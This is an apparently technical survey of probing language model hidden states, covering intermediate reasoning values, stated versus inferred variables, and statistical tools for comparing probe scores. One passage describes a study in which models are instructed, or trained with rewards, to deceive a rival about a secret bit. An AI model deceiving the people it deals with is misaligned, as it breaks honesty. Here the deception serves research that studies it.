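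In a third format, the model had to give A immediately, and it was right 78% of the time. The best probe scores at the answer were 81% for A and 79% for B, even though the model never wrote B. Neither value passed the 90% threshold for being settled, but a model that is wrong in 22% of cases is unlikely to encode the correct answer in 90%. The scores still suggest that the model often worked out both values.

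### Intermediate values in a model that reasons in vectors

If a model writes out its steps, a probe may succeed by detecting the written text. CODI, the model studied in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, avoids this problem by producing six vectors instead of written steps. During training, one mode of the network writes out every step, while the other writes none and learns to produce a similar hidden state just before the answer. The main experiments use a small version with three layers and 256-dimensional hidden states.

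The basic task has three input numbers and two steps. The model multiplies the first two numbers and adds 1, then multiplies the result by the third and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. For the inputs 4, 9 and 6, the first step gives 37, and the second gives 223, which leaves a remainder of 23. The paper calls 37 a bridge value because it is needed to get from the inputs to the answer but does not appear in the text.

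Each map has twelve columns: the three inputs, a marker that opens the latent steps, the six steps, a closing marker and the answer position. It has four rows, one for the starting vectors and one for each layer. The probes choose among 50 values, so a random guess is right 2% of the time. Always guessing one of the most common bridge values would be right about 5% of the time, because multiplication modulo 50 produces some remainders more often than others.

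The bridge value becomes readable at the opening marker after the second layer and stays readable through all six latent steps, with accuracy close to 100%. Probes read the third input nearly perfectly at its own position but largely fail to find it during the latent steps, even though those steps come after it and could have attended to it. They can read it again at the closing marker, with about 100% accuracy, and at the answer position, with about 85%. In this model, a number stated in the prompt is hard to read at the positions where a calculated one is easy to read, because the two reach the answer by different routes. The probes used only problems that the model had solved, so these results describe only successful runs.

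Three-step problems have two bridge values. In most of the models trained this way, the first became readable early in the latent steps and the second near the end, which is the order in which a step-by-step calculation would produce them. In problems with four or more steps, usually only the last one or two values before the answer were readable, even when there were 31 steps.

The arithmetic partly explains this. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so much of the earlier information no longer affects the answer, and a model can often predict it from the last few inputs. Modulo a prime such as 41, multiplying by any of the inputs is reversible, so every earlier input still affects the answer. With that modulus, accuracy fell sharply and the late intermediate values were no longer readable either. A second task, built from arbitrary lookup functions, showed the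 same contrast between steps that discard information and steps that preserve it. An intermediate value can therefore be missing from a map because the model can answer without it or because the model failed to compute it, and only the model's accuracy distinguishes these cases.

### Tracking a state that the text never mentions

Larger models trained on ordinary text may also keep track of values that they never write down. An informal experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open-weight language model, tested this on about 4,000 artificial sessions of an AI agent using a login page. Three failed attempts lock the account, logging out resets the count, and any forbidden action puts the session permanently into a "rule broken" state. A session has six possible states. The text lists only the events, not the states, and the third failure produces the same error message as the first two.

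A linear probe predicted the current state at each event with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common state and 76.9% for a predictor that used only the text. A harder test used cases where the same events in a different order would lead to a different state. The probe reached 80.8% on these, while no method that ignores order could exceed 60.4%, so the hidden states carried information about the order of events as well as which events occurred.

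Probe accuracy was highest at layer 4, but a control task showed that probes on early layers had partly memorised the wording of the templates. The experimenter used layer 18 for the later analysis despite its lower accuracy, because choosing the highest score would have favoured the probe's own learning over the model's.

When the order of events mattered, the probe could not reliably distinguish "two failures" from "locked" at any layer. It was right 50.8% of the time, and putting the lockout rule in the prompt raised this only to 56%. The model seemed to represent the type of event without counting up to three failures.

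The probe's accuracy also changed with position, even when nothing relevant was happening. Immediately after a failed attempt, it identified "two failures" correctly 82% of the time. This fell to 34% after two to four uneventful turns and to 10% after five to eight, while accuracy on "locked" rose from 59% to as high as 96%. The experimenter interpreted this as the model becoming more certain of the lockout. But a locked account stays locked, so long uneventful stretches may be more common in that state, and a probe that can't decode the count would learn to predict the state from the delay.

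A further check also suggests that the probe was guessing. The experimenter trained two new probes on separate halves of the data and compared them on the cases the original probe got wrong. If the model had stored a definite but incorrect count, both probes should have found it. They agreed in only 34% of these cases, although the original probe had been 79% to 93% confident in its wrong answers.

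### Where a value is readable and where the model computes it

A probe map shows where a value can be read linearly, but not which components calculate it. The first bright cell in the map may therefore not be where the model calculates the value. Some earlier work looked more directly for the components that perform the calculation. Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to recover proof trees from the attention patterns of language models, and Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) analysed how a small transformer finds paths through trees.

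A linear probe can first succeed at a different layer or token position from the one where the model computes the variable. It may succeed too early if it does part of the calculation itself, as it can with addition. It may succeed too late if the model first represents the value nonlinearly, or at the wrong position if attention has brought in a value that the model computed elsewhere.

The CODI experiments separate some of these possibilities. In one, the researchers took two problems with the same third input but different bridge values and swapped a hidden state from one run into the other. A swap at the opening marker made the model give the other problem's answer in 90% of cases. The rate was 80% at the first latent step, 72% at the second, and 0.5% at the fifth, even though the bridge value was readable at all four positions.

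In a different intervention, the researchers restricted which positions the answer could attend to. Accuracy fell to 3.8% when they blocked its attention to both markers and all the latent steps. It was 97% with only the second latent step open, 94% with only the third, and 4.9% with only the opening marker, even though a swap at that marker was the most effective. The value evidently starts at the opening marker and reaches the answer through the latent steps. Accuracy was still 47% with only the fifth step open, so that step held a usable copy of the value, but changing that copy made almost no difference while earlier copies were available.

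A probe can read this bridge value from the opening marker through the sixth latent step. But changing the value has the most effect at the opening marker and the first two steps, and the answer position can use it most successfully from the first four steps.

The layers where a probe best reads the answer can also differ from the layers where changing a hidden state most affects the answer. Pengmei and colleagues replaced individual hidden states in their comparison models with states from a run in which they had changed one word of the question, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In the models that answered directly, the drop was concentrated in layers 1 to 7 and then faded, but the answer probe scored highest near the output. Attention had presumably already moved the relevant information from the question's words to the last position by the late layers, so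 replacing the states at those words had little effect.

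## Are simple variables easier to read than reasoning variables?

Probes usually score higher on facts stated in the text than on conclusions that take reasoning, or reach the same score on those facts at an earlier layer. In one exception, probes on CODI's latent steps could read a calculated value but largely missed a number from the prompt. However, few studies have tested both kinds of variable on the same prompts, and a lower score can have causes unrelated to reasoning.

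### Nine datasets in nine models

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models represent simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. They used nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA 2 and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and nine datasets with yes-or-no labels. For every layer, they fitted a logistic regression probe on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest.

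Three datasets concern facts. Cities, for instance, contains true and false statements about which country a city is in. Four concern the tone of a text. Two of these cover whether a film review is positive, one whether a headline is sarcastic, and one whether a tweet is hateful. The last two datasets involve reasoning. StrategyQA contains questions that require combining several pieces of background knowledge, such as whether a llama could give birth twice during a war of 1945–46. Each Coinflip question describes who flips a coin and who does not, then asks whether the coin is still heads up.

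The table gives the accuracy of probes on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA for seven of the datasets. The last column is the average accuracy of three other models that answered the questions themselves.

| Dataset | First layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | Last layer | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 48.1% | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 92.0% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 73.2% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
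| HateEval | 71.9% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 76.4% |
| CommonClaim (general knowledge) | 74.1% | 73.3% | 75.8% | 75.0% | 64.9% |
| Counterfact (true or false facts) | 48.6% | 76.3% | 81.2% | 76.0% | 71.3% |
| StrategyQA | 56.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Coinflip | 47.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% | 64.5% | 59.2% |

Accuracy on Cities is almost perfect a quarter of the way through the network. Accuracy on StrategyQA and Coinflip peaks in the middle layers and then declines. StrategyQA accuracy passes 70%, the threshold Jin and colleagues use for effective comprehension, in some models but not others, and it reaches only about 64% in the smallest Qwen model.

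To compare the curves, Jin and colleagues define two depths. If αᵢ is the accuracy at layer i of a model with d layers, then

jumping point = the smallest i/d for which αᵢ / αᵢ₋₁ ≥ 1.1

converging point = the largest i/d for which |αᵢ / αᵢ₋₁ − 1| < 0.03

They find that larger models in a family usually converge earlier and reach higher peaks, although on Coinflip the larger Qwen models converge later. The definitions of jumping point and converging point both have drawbacks. A curve that climbs from 50% to 90% in steps of four percentage points never has a jumping point, because even its first step is a relative increase of only 8%. If the definition of converging point is taken literally, any curve that ends flat converges at the last layer. The early converging points in the results must therefore come from a slightly different rule, perhaps the first layer after which the curve stays flat.

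A more serious problem is that the definition of difficulty is circular. Jin and colleagues call a dataset easy if probes score well on it in the early or middle layers, and complex if probes succeed only in deeper layers or not at all, so easy datasets become readable earlier by definition. Prompted accuracy is an independent measure of difficulty, and the paper reports a significant correlation between the two measures. But of the nine datasets, CommonClaim had the second-lowest prompted accuracy and sarcasm the third-lowest, at 66%, and both are in the easy group.

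CommonClaim seems to be there because of its class balance. Its accuracy curve is flat from the first layer, which Jin and colleagues interpret as early understanding. But the first-layer probe in the table has an F1 score of only 0.03, and F1 is high only when a probe finds most of the positive examples without many false alarms. This probe evidently gave nearly every statement the more common label and was right 74% of the time. AUROC, which class balance does not inflate like this, rose from 0.62 at the first layer to 0.75 halfway through the network. So probes read CommonClaim better in deeper layers, but the accuracy curve doesn't show the improvement.

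The complex group, which contains StrategyQA, Coinflip and Counterfact, also doesn't isolate reasoning variables, because Counterfact needs only a recalled fact, much like Cities. The datasets also differ in topic, length and wording. The StrategyQA prompts, for example, begin with a worked answer to a different question. Even irrelevant text can shift the curve of probe accuracy across layers. When Jin and colleagues put "aaa" or "bbb" in front of film reviews and headlines, probes on Gemma 2B needed deeper layers to reach the same accuracy, although the task was no more complex.

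Coinflip provides better evidence, because its label is an extended version of XOR. The coin is still heads up if an even number of people flipped it. In the published examples, four people each either flip the coin or leave it alone. If both are equally likely, no weighted sum of these four facts can give the right answer more than 11 times in 16, or 69%. Answering "yes" whenever at least two people flip reaches this limit. Probes on the middle layers exceed it, with 82.5% in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and 91.5% in the 7-billion-parameter one. The dataset has only 500 examples, so these scores are uncertain by several points, but the middle layers had probably combined the flips. The first-layer probe on Gemma 7B scored 69%, which is possible without combining them.

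The low scores on StrategyQA are harder to interpret. A model that can't answer a question has no correct answer to encode. The three models that Jin and colleagues prompted were not among the nine they probed, so the prompting results don't directly show whether the probed models could answer the questions.

### Logical deduction in encoder models

*Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (Pirozelli, José and colleagues, 2023) looked at a more uniform set of reasoning variables. Each example in its four datasets lists some facts and rules and then a hypothesis, and is labeled by whether the hypothesis follows from them. The Max puzzle could be one of these examples. In encoder models, unlike the models described so far, every token can attend to the whole input, including later tokens. Encoder models are also usually trained to fill in missing words instead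 of predicting the next one.

The main experiments used RoBERTa-large, an encoder with 24 layers. Pirozelli and colleagues probed the original model and also fine-tuned it by continuing its training on each dataset in turn.

| Dataset | Possible labels | Always guessing the most common label | Probe on the original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 3 | 35.3% | 32.9% | 64.7% |
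| LogicNLI | 4 | 25.0% | 25.5% | 72.7% |
| RuleTaker | 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 99.8% |
| SimpleLogic | 2 | 50.0% | 61.2% | 90.8% |

Pirozelli and colleagues then probed every layer of the fine-tuned models at a special token at the start of the input. Probe accuracy stayed close to the original model's through the lower and middle layers, then rose steeply in the last few. On SimpleLogic it also rose early, which they think may be due to shallow cues such as the number of premises.

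The late rise fits the idea that reasoning variables become readable last, since other studies have found sentence length in the lower layers of such models and grammatical structure in the middle ones. But Pirozelli and colleagues did not probe for a simple variable themselves, and a probe for a stated fact, such as whether Bob is red, might also have failed at the special token until late in the network. Fine-tuning trained the model to produce the label from this token's final state and did not require the label to appear there sooner. The model could have worked out the label at other positions and moved it to this token at the end.

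It is also unclear how much deduction the late layers contained. If fine-tuning had taught the model to reason in general, probes for one dataset should have worked well on a model trained on another. Probes for RuleTaker reached 69% on the LogicNLI model and 51% on the SimpleLogic model (chance is 50%), and a probe for LogicNLI reached 36% on the RuleTaker model (chance is 25%). Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned statistical features of each dataset, so the late rise may show where those features become readable.

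### The same bit, stated or inferred

A cleaner comparison keeps the variable the same and changes only whether the prompt states it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) comes close to this with a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and give a rival the opposite value. The prompt states the bit in one version of the game, and the model has to infer it in the other. For example, if queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the rule is that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer items than Q, then the bit is 0.

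The probes read the last prompt token. Jayabahu trained them on conversations with both allies and rivals, so that the probes had to track the bit itself and not the answer the model was supposed to give. In Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC for the stated bit was 1.000 by layer 4. For the inferred bit, it was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. The exact layer where it rose is unknown because Jayabahu sampled layers up to eight apart.

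The long stretch at chance is expected from the design. The inferred bit is the XOR of two features, which queue is longer and whether the rule specifies "more" or "fewer". Reversing either one reverses the bit, so a linear probe could succeed only once some layer had combined them. The probe also worked on new wordings. When trained on two of the four prompt templates and tested on the other two, it had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards.

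In Gemma, the inferred bit became readable at a later layer than the stated bit, but was then just as easy to read. Qwen2.5-14B also reached 1.000 on the inferred bit, from layer 32. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower, with 0.87 and 0.96 at the final layer in two separate runs. The Gemma comparison is not exact, because the stated-bit result comes from a model that Jayabahu had trained with rewards to deceive rivals, while the inferred-bit result comes from one that was only instructed to do so. This difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than twelve layers. Jayabahu also published a stated-bit curve for a Gemma model with only instructions, which is a closer match and also reaches 1.000 by the final layer.

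Facts do not always become readable in the order a person would derive them. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions that chain two to four recalled facts, such as a question about the mother of the director of a certain film. It used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a different prompt and checks which words the model writes. For chains of four facts in Llama 3, the final answer first appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average. The three intermediate entities followed in reverse order, at layers 6.1, 13.2 and 19.4, and the entity named in the question came last, at layer 28.2.

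These figures are not a strong counterexample, because Patchscopes may do more than read what was already in the state. The model's remaining layers process the inserted state before the model writes anything, and they may complete part of the chain. A linear probe can't do this, so its results could be quite different. The late appearance of the named entity is more believable, since the model has to produce an answer at the last token, not repeat the question.

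### Two variables from the same prompt

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) trained probes for two variables on the same hidden states in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each puzzle shows the model two, four, six or eight cards, each with a cost, a weight, a colour, a type and a list of compatible cards. The model has to choose three cards (or both, if there are only two) that stay within a cost budget and a weight budget, include a required colour, do not repeat a type too often and are all compatible with each other. Each puzzle has exactly one valid choice, and there are 400 puzzles for each number of cards.

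The models could read the cards. Qwen2.5-VL-3B made no mistakes on 8,000 cards shown one at a time. With eight cards in view, it answered every question about the cards correctly in 362 of the 400 puzzles but found the valid choice in only 5.8% of those 362. Larger models also had trouble, with Gemma-3-27B solving 19.75% of the eight-card puzzles.

Dai and colleagues then probed four models at the last token of the puzzle prompt, before the models had written anything. A membership probe predicts whether a particular card, such as card A, belongs to the valid choice. A correctness probe predicts whether the model will solve the puzzle. They chose the layer using only the training data. The table gives the average AUROC over five data splits.

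| Model and input | Cards | Membership | Correctness | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, images | 4 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 53% |
| | 6 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 18% |
| | 8 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 4 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 61% |
| | 6 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 18% |
| | 8 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 10% |

Membership was easier to read than correctness in every case. With eight cards, membership scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.75 across all four models and both kinds of input, compared with 0.52 to 0.61 for correctness. When Dai and colleagues trained the correctness probes on shuffled labels, the scores averaged close to 0.5, but individual scores at eight cards typically varied by about 0.1 around that average. Some of the correctness scores are therefore hard to tell from chance.

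Working out membership takes as much reasoning as anything in the puzzle, because a card belongs to the valid choice only if it fits with two others and with both budgets. Comparing membership with correctness therefore doesn't compare a simple variable with a reasoning variable, although correctness also depends on what the model does later. A stated fact, such as the colour of card A, would be the natural simple variable, but Dai and colleagues tested stated facts only by asking the models in separate prompts. A colour probe on the same states would show whether these facts are still readable when membership starts to become harder to read.

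The decline in membership scores has at least two possible causes. Larger puzzles may be harder for the models, and small puzzles may allow a shortcut. With four cards there are four ways to choose three, and the compatibility rule alone leaves an average of 1.19 of them. A probe could score almost perfectly by detecting the one card that doesn't match the rest. With eight cards there are 56 ways to choose three, and compatibility leaves an average of 3.36, so a probe that reads only compatibility would do worse even if the models represented it equally well.

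Scores also differ widely between cards, which the averages don't show. In Gemma-3-12B with eight cards described in text, the membership score was 0.95 for card A but only 0.60 for card F. Card A is the first card, and if it belongs to the solution, the model will probably name it first. Card A's score may be high partly because the model is preparing the start of its answer, but this is untested.

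Dai and colleagues also used activation patching to test when the prompt's hidden states influence the choice. They made one card outside the solution tempting by altering it to be cheap, light and of the required colour, but still incompatible with the others. They kept the puzzles that a model solved in the original version but failed in the altered one. Then they reran each altered puzzle, replacing the hidden states at every prompt position with those from the original.

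For Qwen2.5-VL-3B with four cards, this gave 99 puzzles. Replacing the states after the first of the model's 36 layers restored a valid answer in 96% of them, while using states from an unrelated puzzle restored none. Replacing the states about 70% of the way through the model worked in 88% of cases, but three layers later it worked in only 3%. By then, the information needed for the answer had probably already moved from the prompt to the positions where the model writes its answer. In Gemma-3-4B the effect disappeared at around 60% of the model's depth, and in InternVL3-8B it lasted to at least 85%.

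At the layer with the 88% result, replacing only the image positions had an advantage of 37 percentage points over unrelated states, compared with 36 points for replacing only the text positions and 88 points for replacing both. The information the model used was still spread across both groups of positions at that layer. A probe at the last prompt token can read only information that has reached that token, so a modest membership score there may underestimate what the model has computed at other positions.

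### Four explanations for a low score

Suppose a probe scores lower on "cold" than on "red" in the Max puzzle. The model may not have computed that Max is cold, may have computed it at a different position, or may represent the result in a form that a linear probe can't read. The labels for "cold" may also be harder for the probe to learn. Any of these four explanations would produce the same low score, but further tests can distinguish them.

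The easiest way to check whether the model works out the conclusion is to make it answer immediately. If its answers are no better than chance, there is probably no conclusion for a probe to find. On questions that chain two lookups, the small transformers that Pengmei and colleagues trained without a chain of thought answered every familiar question correctly and none about new entities, so a low probe score on the new ones would not be surprising. If the immediate answers are correct, the model does work out the conclusion, but it may do so after the probed layer. Correct answers after a chain of thought are weaker evidence, since the model may have worked out the conclusion while writing.

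A model can also complete one step and fail at the next. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) tracked a small model's progress on two-step questions using the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer. Midway through training, the model still failed on questions whose second step used a fact it had seen only on its own. But when the first fact was familiar, the lens recovered the entity connecting the two steps in 98.8% of cases. A high score for the intermediate value "round" would therefore not show that the model can get from "round" to "cold".

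A researcher can probe every token, not just the last, to test whether the conclusion is at another position. If "cold" is unreadable at the question mark but readable at the end of the third sentence, the model has computed it but not moved it to the question mark. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) did this for logic problems, with a readout that needs no training labels. The readout rotates a hidden state to line up with the model's output, then checks whether the state marks a statement as provable. Traces of the proved intermediate steps appeared across the whole problem text, so a probe at the last token alone would have missed most of them. The traces were clearer in models with more layers.

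If a model stored a variable nonlinearly, a small nonlinear probe should score higher than a linear one on the same states. Pirozelli and colleagues found that a three-layer probe did about as well as a linear one, including on the original RoBERTa, where both were near chance on three of the four datasets. This makes it unlikely that the special token held the answer in a moderately nonlinear form. A higher nonlinear score could also mean, as with XOR, that the probe combines the facts itself, so it helps to run both probes at every layer. If the nonlinear probe reaches its full score as soon as "Max is red" and the two rules are readable, it is probably doing the deduction. If its score jumps at a later layer while the linear probe's score stays low, that layer has probably computed something that the linear probe can't read.

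The labels are a likely cause of a low score when a probe has few examples, very unequal classes or unreliable annotations. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, even a probe that reads the variable perfectly will have about 90% accuracy. Such errors may affect CommonClaim, where two people judged whether each statement was common knowledge, but they can't affect Coinflip, where the label follows from the text. A learning curve, which plots the score against the number of training examples, helps detect a shortage of data. If the score is still rising when the examples run out, the probe could extract more from a larger training set.

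Another check is to limit the easier variable's probe to the same number of positive examples. In the card puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved only 23 of the 400 eight-card puzzles shown as images, so its correctness probe had only 23 positive examples, including those reserved for testing. Each membership probe had at least 135. If a membership probe with only 23 positive examples also scored about 0.58, the gap between the two variables would be due more to the number of examples than to the model.

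## How can probe scores from two tasks be compared fairly?

Suppose, with invented figures, that one probe picks Max's colour from eight equally common colours with 80% accuracy, and another predicts a puzzle's conclusion, whether Max is cold, with 85% accuracy. A blind guess would get the conclusion right in half of the puzzles but the colour right in only one out of eight, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean the conclusion is easier to read.

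### A common scale

Chance-corrected accuracy allows for this difference. If a is the accuracy and c is the chance level,

chance-corrected accuracy = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Probe scores can be compared fairly by rescaling them so that a blind guess scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. The colour probe's score of 0.80 becomes (0.80 − 0.125) / 0.875 = 0.77, and the conclusion probe's score of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70, so the colour probe now ranks higher.

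The formula assumes that a probe reads the answer correctly in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the expression above. The correction works less well when a probe has partial information. A probe that always narrows eight colours down to two and then picks one at random is right half the time, which gives a corrected score of 0.43. But it has removed two of the three bits of uncertainty, so a measure based on the probabilities it assigns would give it 0.67.

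If some labels are more common than others, c should be the frequency of the most common one. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained logistic regression probes on GPT-2. The probes scored 81% at predicting whether two phrases refer to the same thing (coreference) and 71% at predicting a phrase's type, such as noun phrase. But always giving the most common label would score 78% on coreference and 36% on phrase type. The corrected scores are 0.13 for coreference and 0.55 for phrase type.

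The chance level also depends on what counts as a correct answer. This helps explain why probes trained on shuffled labels scored as well as probes trained on real ones on the object-colour task in *Steerable but Not Decodable*. The study counted a probe as correct if the right answer was among its top ten guesses, but the task had only about eight colours, so a probe could score highly just by learning which colours occur.

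### Error reduction

Chance-corrected accuracy is the same as 1 − (1 − a) / (1 − c), which is the share of a guesser's errors that the probe avoids. In this form it extends to numerical variables, which have no accuracy. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, define

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

One study tested whether probes could predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from the vectors that six models produce for the city names. For the control, it shuffled the target coordinates at random, trained the same kind of probe on them, and averaged the error over ten shuffles. A linear probe on the larger BERT model reduced the error by 0.555. The predictions were still poor in absolute terms, since the average errors in this part of the study were mostly between 2,500 and 5,000 km.

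A ratio can also be high because its denominator is large. When Liétard and colleagues used linear probes to predict the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the largest error of the six models on the real task but also the best error reduction, 0.372, because its control error was even larger. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), which probes models of simple physical systems, avoids this problem by training one control probe for each variable and dividing every model's error by the same control error.

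### Description length

Accuracy and error reduction don't reflect how much training data a probe needed. Probes for two variables can both reach 95% accuracy, one after 50 examples and the other after 5,000. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that reflects this difference.

They imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If neither side uses the hidden states, each of K possible labels costs log₂ K bits, so n labels cost n log₂ K. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, the sender transmits a small first block of t₁ labels at this price. Both sides then train an identical probe on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the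 probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived:

description length = t₁ log₂ K + the sum of −log₂ p over all later labels

The blocks start at 0.1% of the data and roughly double in size. If a probe learns a variable from a few examples, most labels take few bits to encode. Slower learning makes the total code longer because the early probes predict many labels badly.

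To compare variables with different numbers of labels, Voita and Titov divide n log₂ K by the description length and call the result compression. Encoding the labels for 2,000 puzzles without the hidden states takes 6,000 bits for an eight-way colour and 2,000 bits for a yes-or-no conclusion. If the online codes took 1,500 and 800 bits, the compression would be 4 for the colour and 2.5 for the conclusion.

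Both variables need the same number of examples, because early labels take more bits to encode and make up a smaller share of a larger dataset. They also need the same label balance. With a 90/10 split, a probe that learns only the two label frequencies needs 0.47 bits per label, less than half the 1 bit of a uniform code, without using the representation. A code based on label frequencies, which Voita and Titov also mention, is a better baseline when labels are unbalanced.

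### Sampling error

Even on a common scale, a difference between two scores may be due to the choice of test puzzles. For n independent test items, the standard error of an accuracy is

SE = √(a(1 − a) / n)

At 85% accuracy on 200 items, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 80% to 90%. Chance correction divides this error by 1 − c = 0.5, which doubles it, so the conclusion probe's corrected score is 0.70 ± 0.10. If the colour probe's 80% came from 200 other puzzles, the gap of 0.07 between the corrected scores would have a standard error of 0.06, so the reversal in the example could easily be noise.

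*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting this standard error for tests of language models, and the same formula applies to probes. The formula assumes that the items are independent, which is far from true for tokens from the same reasoning trace. Neighbouring hidden states come from the same question and nearly the same preceding text. If the label is the final answer, they also share the label, so a probe that is wrong at one token will often be wrong at the next.

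Suppose a researcher collects 100 tokens from each of 200 traces and scores 85% on the resulting 20,000 states. The formula for independent items gives a standard error of 0.25 points. But if the probe is always either right on a whole trace or wrong on all of it, there are really only 200 results, and the standard error is still 2.5 points. Real cases fall in between. If the scores of any two states from a trace have a correlation of ρ, then m states are worth

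m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 100 tokens are worth about two independent samples, and even with ρ = 0.1 they are worth only about nine.

Researchers do not have to estimate ρ. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for related questions, use the scores directly. If sᵢ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error, and s̄ is the overall accuracy, then

SE = (1/n) √(sum over traces of (sum of sᵢ − s̄ within the trace)²)

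When a trace contains mostly errors or mostly successes, its deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score.

None of these formulas account for the variation that comes from training the probe on a different sample. To measure that variation, a researcher has to repeat the whole procedure with new splits, keeping each trace entirely on one side of each split.

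### Any labels can fit a small dataset

A probe can also fit its training examples when the model's activations carry no information about the labels. In two dimensions, a straight line can separate any yes/no labelling of three points that don't all lie on one line. With four points, some labellings can't be separated this way, such as XOR. More generally, a linear probe on d coordinates can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points, as long as no point lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others.

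The proof is short. Write yes as +1 and no as −1, and look for weights w and a constant b such that, for every example i,

w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ

Fitting a linear probe exactly to n points in d dimensions means solving n linear equations with d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, the equations are independent, so a solution exists for any labels. With more points, a linear probe cannot separate some labellings, but with 2(d + 1) points it can still separate half of all possible yes-or-no labellings.

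*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* used 750 prompts and hidden states with 5,120 coordinates. With fewer prompts than coordinates, a linear probe could separate any three groups of prompts, even random ones, so a plot showing it separating the deductive, inductive and abductive prompts would prove nothing if the probe had been fitted to all of them. The paper's 100% accuracy is more meaningful because it comes from cross-validation, which scores each prompt with a probe trained on others. With random labels, accuracy would be about 33%. The hidden states therefore contained a pattern that carried over to new prompts, although that pattern was not the type of reasoning.

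### Shuffled labels

The simplest check on a held-out score is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels and leaves the hidden states and test labels unchanged. A probe trained this way should score at chance on the test set. If it does better, the test labels may be unbalanced, or information may have leaked between the training and test sets. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how high a score can get by luck.

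As a check on dimension, the same study multiplies each hidden state by a fixed random matrix, reducing it to 64 numbers, and trains the probe on those. A probe on 64 numbers is guaranteed to fit arbitrary labels only for up to 65 examples.

Shuffling the labels can't show which pattern a successful probe has found. The probe for types of reasoning passed a test with 5,000 shuffles, with a probability below 0.0002 of getting its score under random labels, but it was detecting the wrong property. For this reason, *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model was trained on test questions, adds a second control, the best classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

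Testing a probe on shuffled labels also underestimates how much it can memorise. A random label on one example doesn't help predict the label on any other, so the probe fails on the test set however much it memorised in training. In a real task, memorisation often helps on new examples. If "red" is nearly always an adjective, a probe that recognises the word and remembers its usual label will do well on new sentences.

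### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed random labels that carry over to new examples. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent networks instead of a transformer, for the part of speech of each word, using 45 possible tags and 39,832 training sentences. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, with the same tag frequencies as in the real data, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. For example, "red" might be labeled a verb in every sentence.

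The control task gives each word an arbitrary label unrelated to grammar. To predict the label, a probe has to identify the word from its hidden state and memorise the label that goes with it. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus correct guesses on the others. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
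|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear and nonlinear probes labelled parts of speech almost equally well, but the larger nonlinear probe could memorise nearly all of the arbitrary tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Compressing the hidden state to ten numbers inside either probe reduced memorisation and barely lowered part-of-speech accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit probes, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. It did not reliably help the nonlinear probes.

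Selectivity also reversed the ranking of the layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can rely more on memorised tags.

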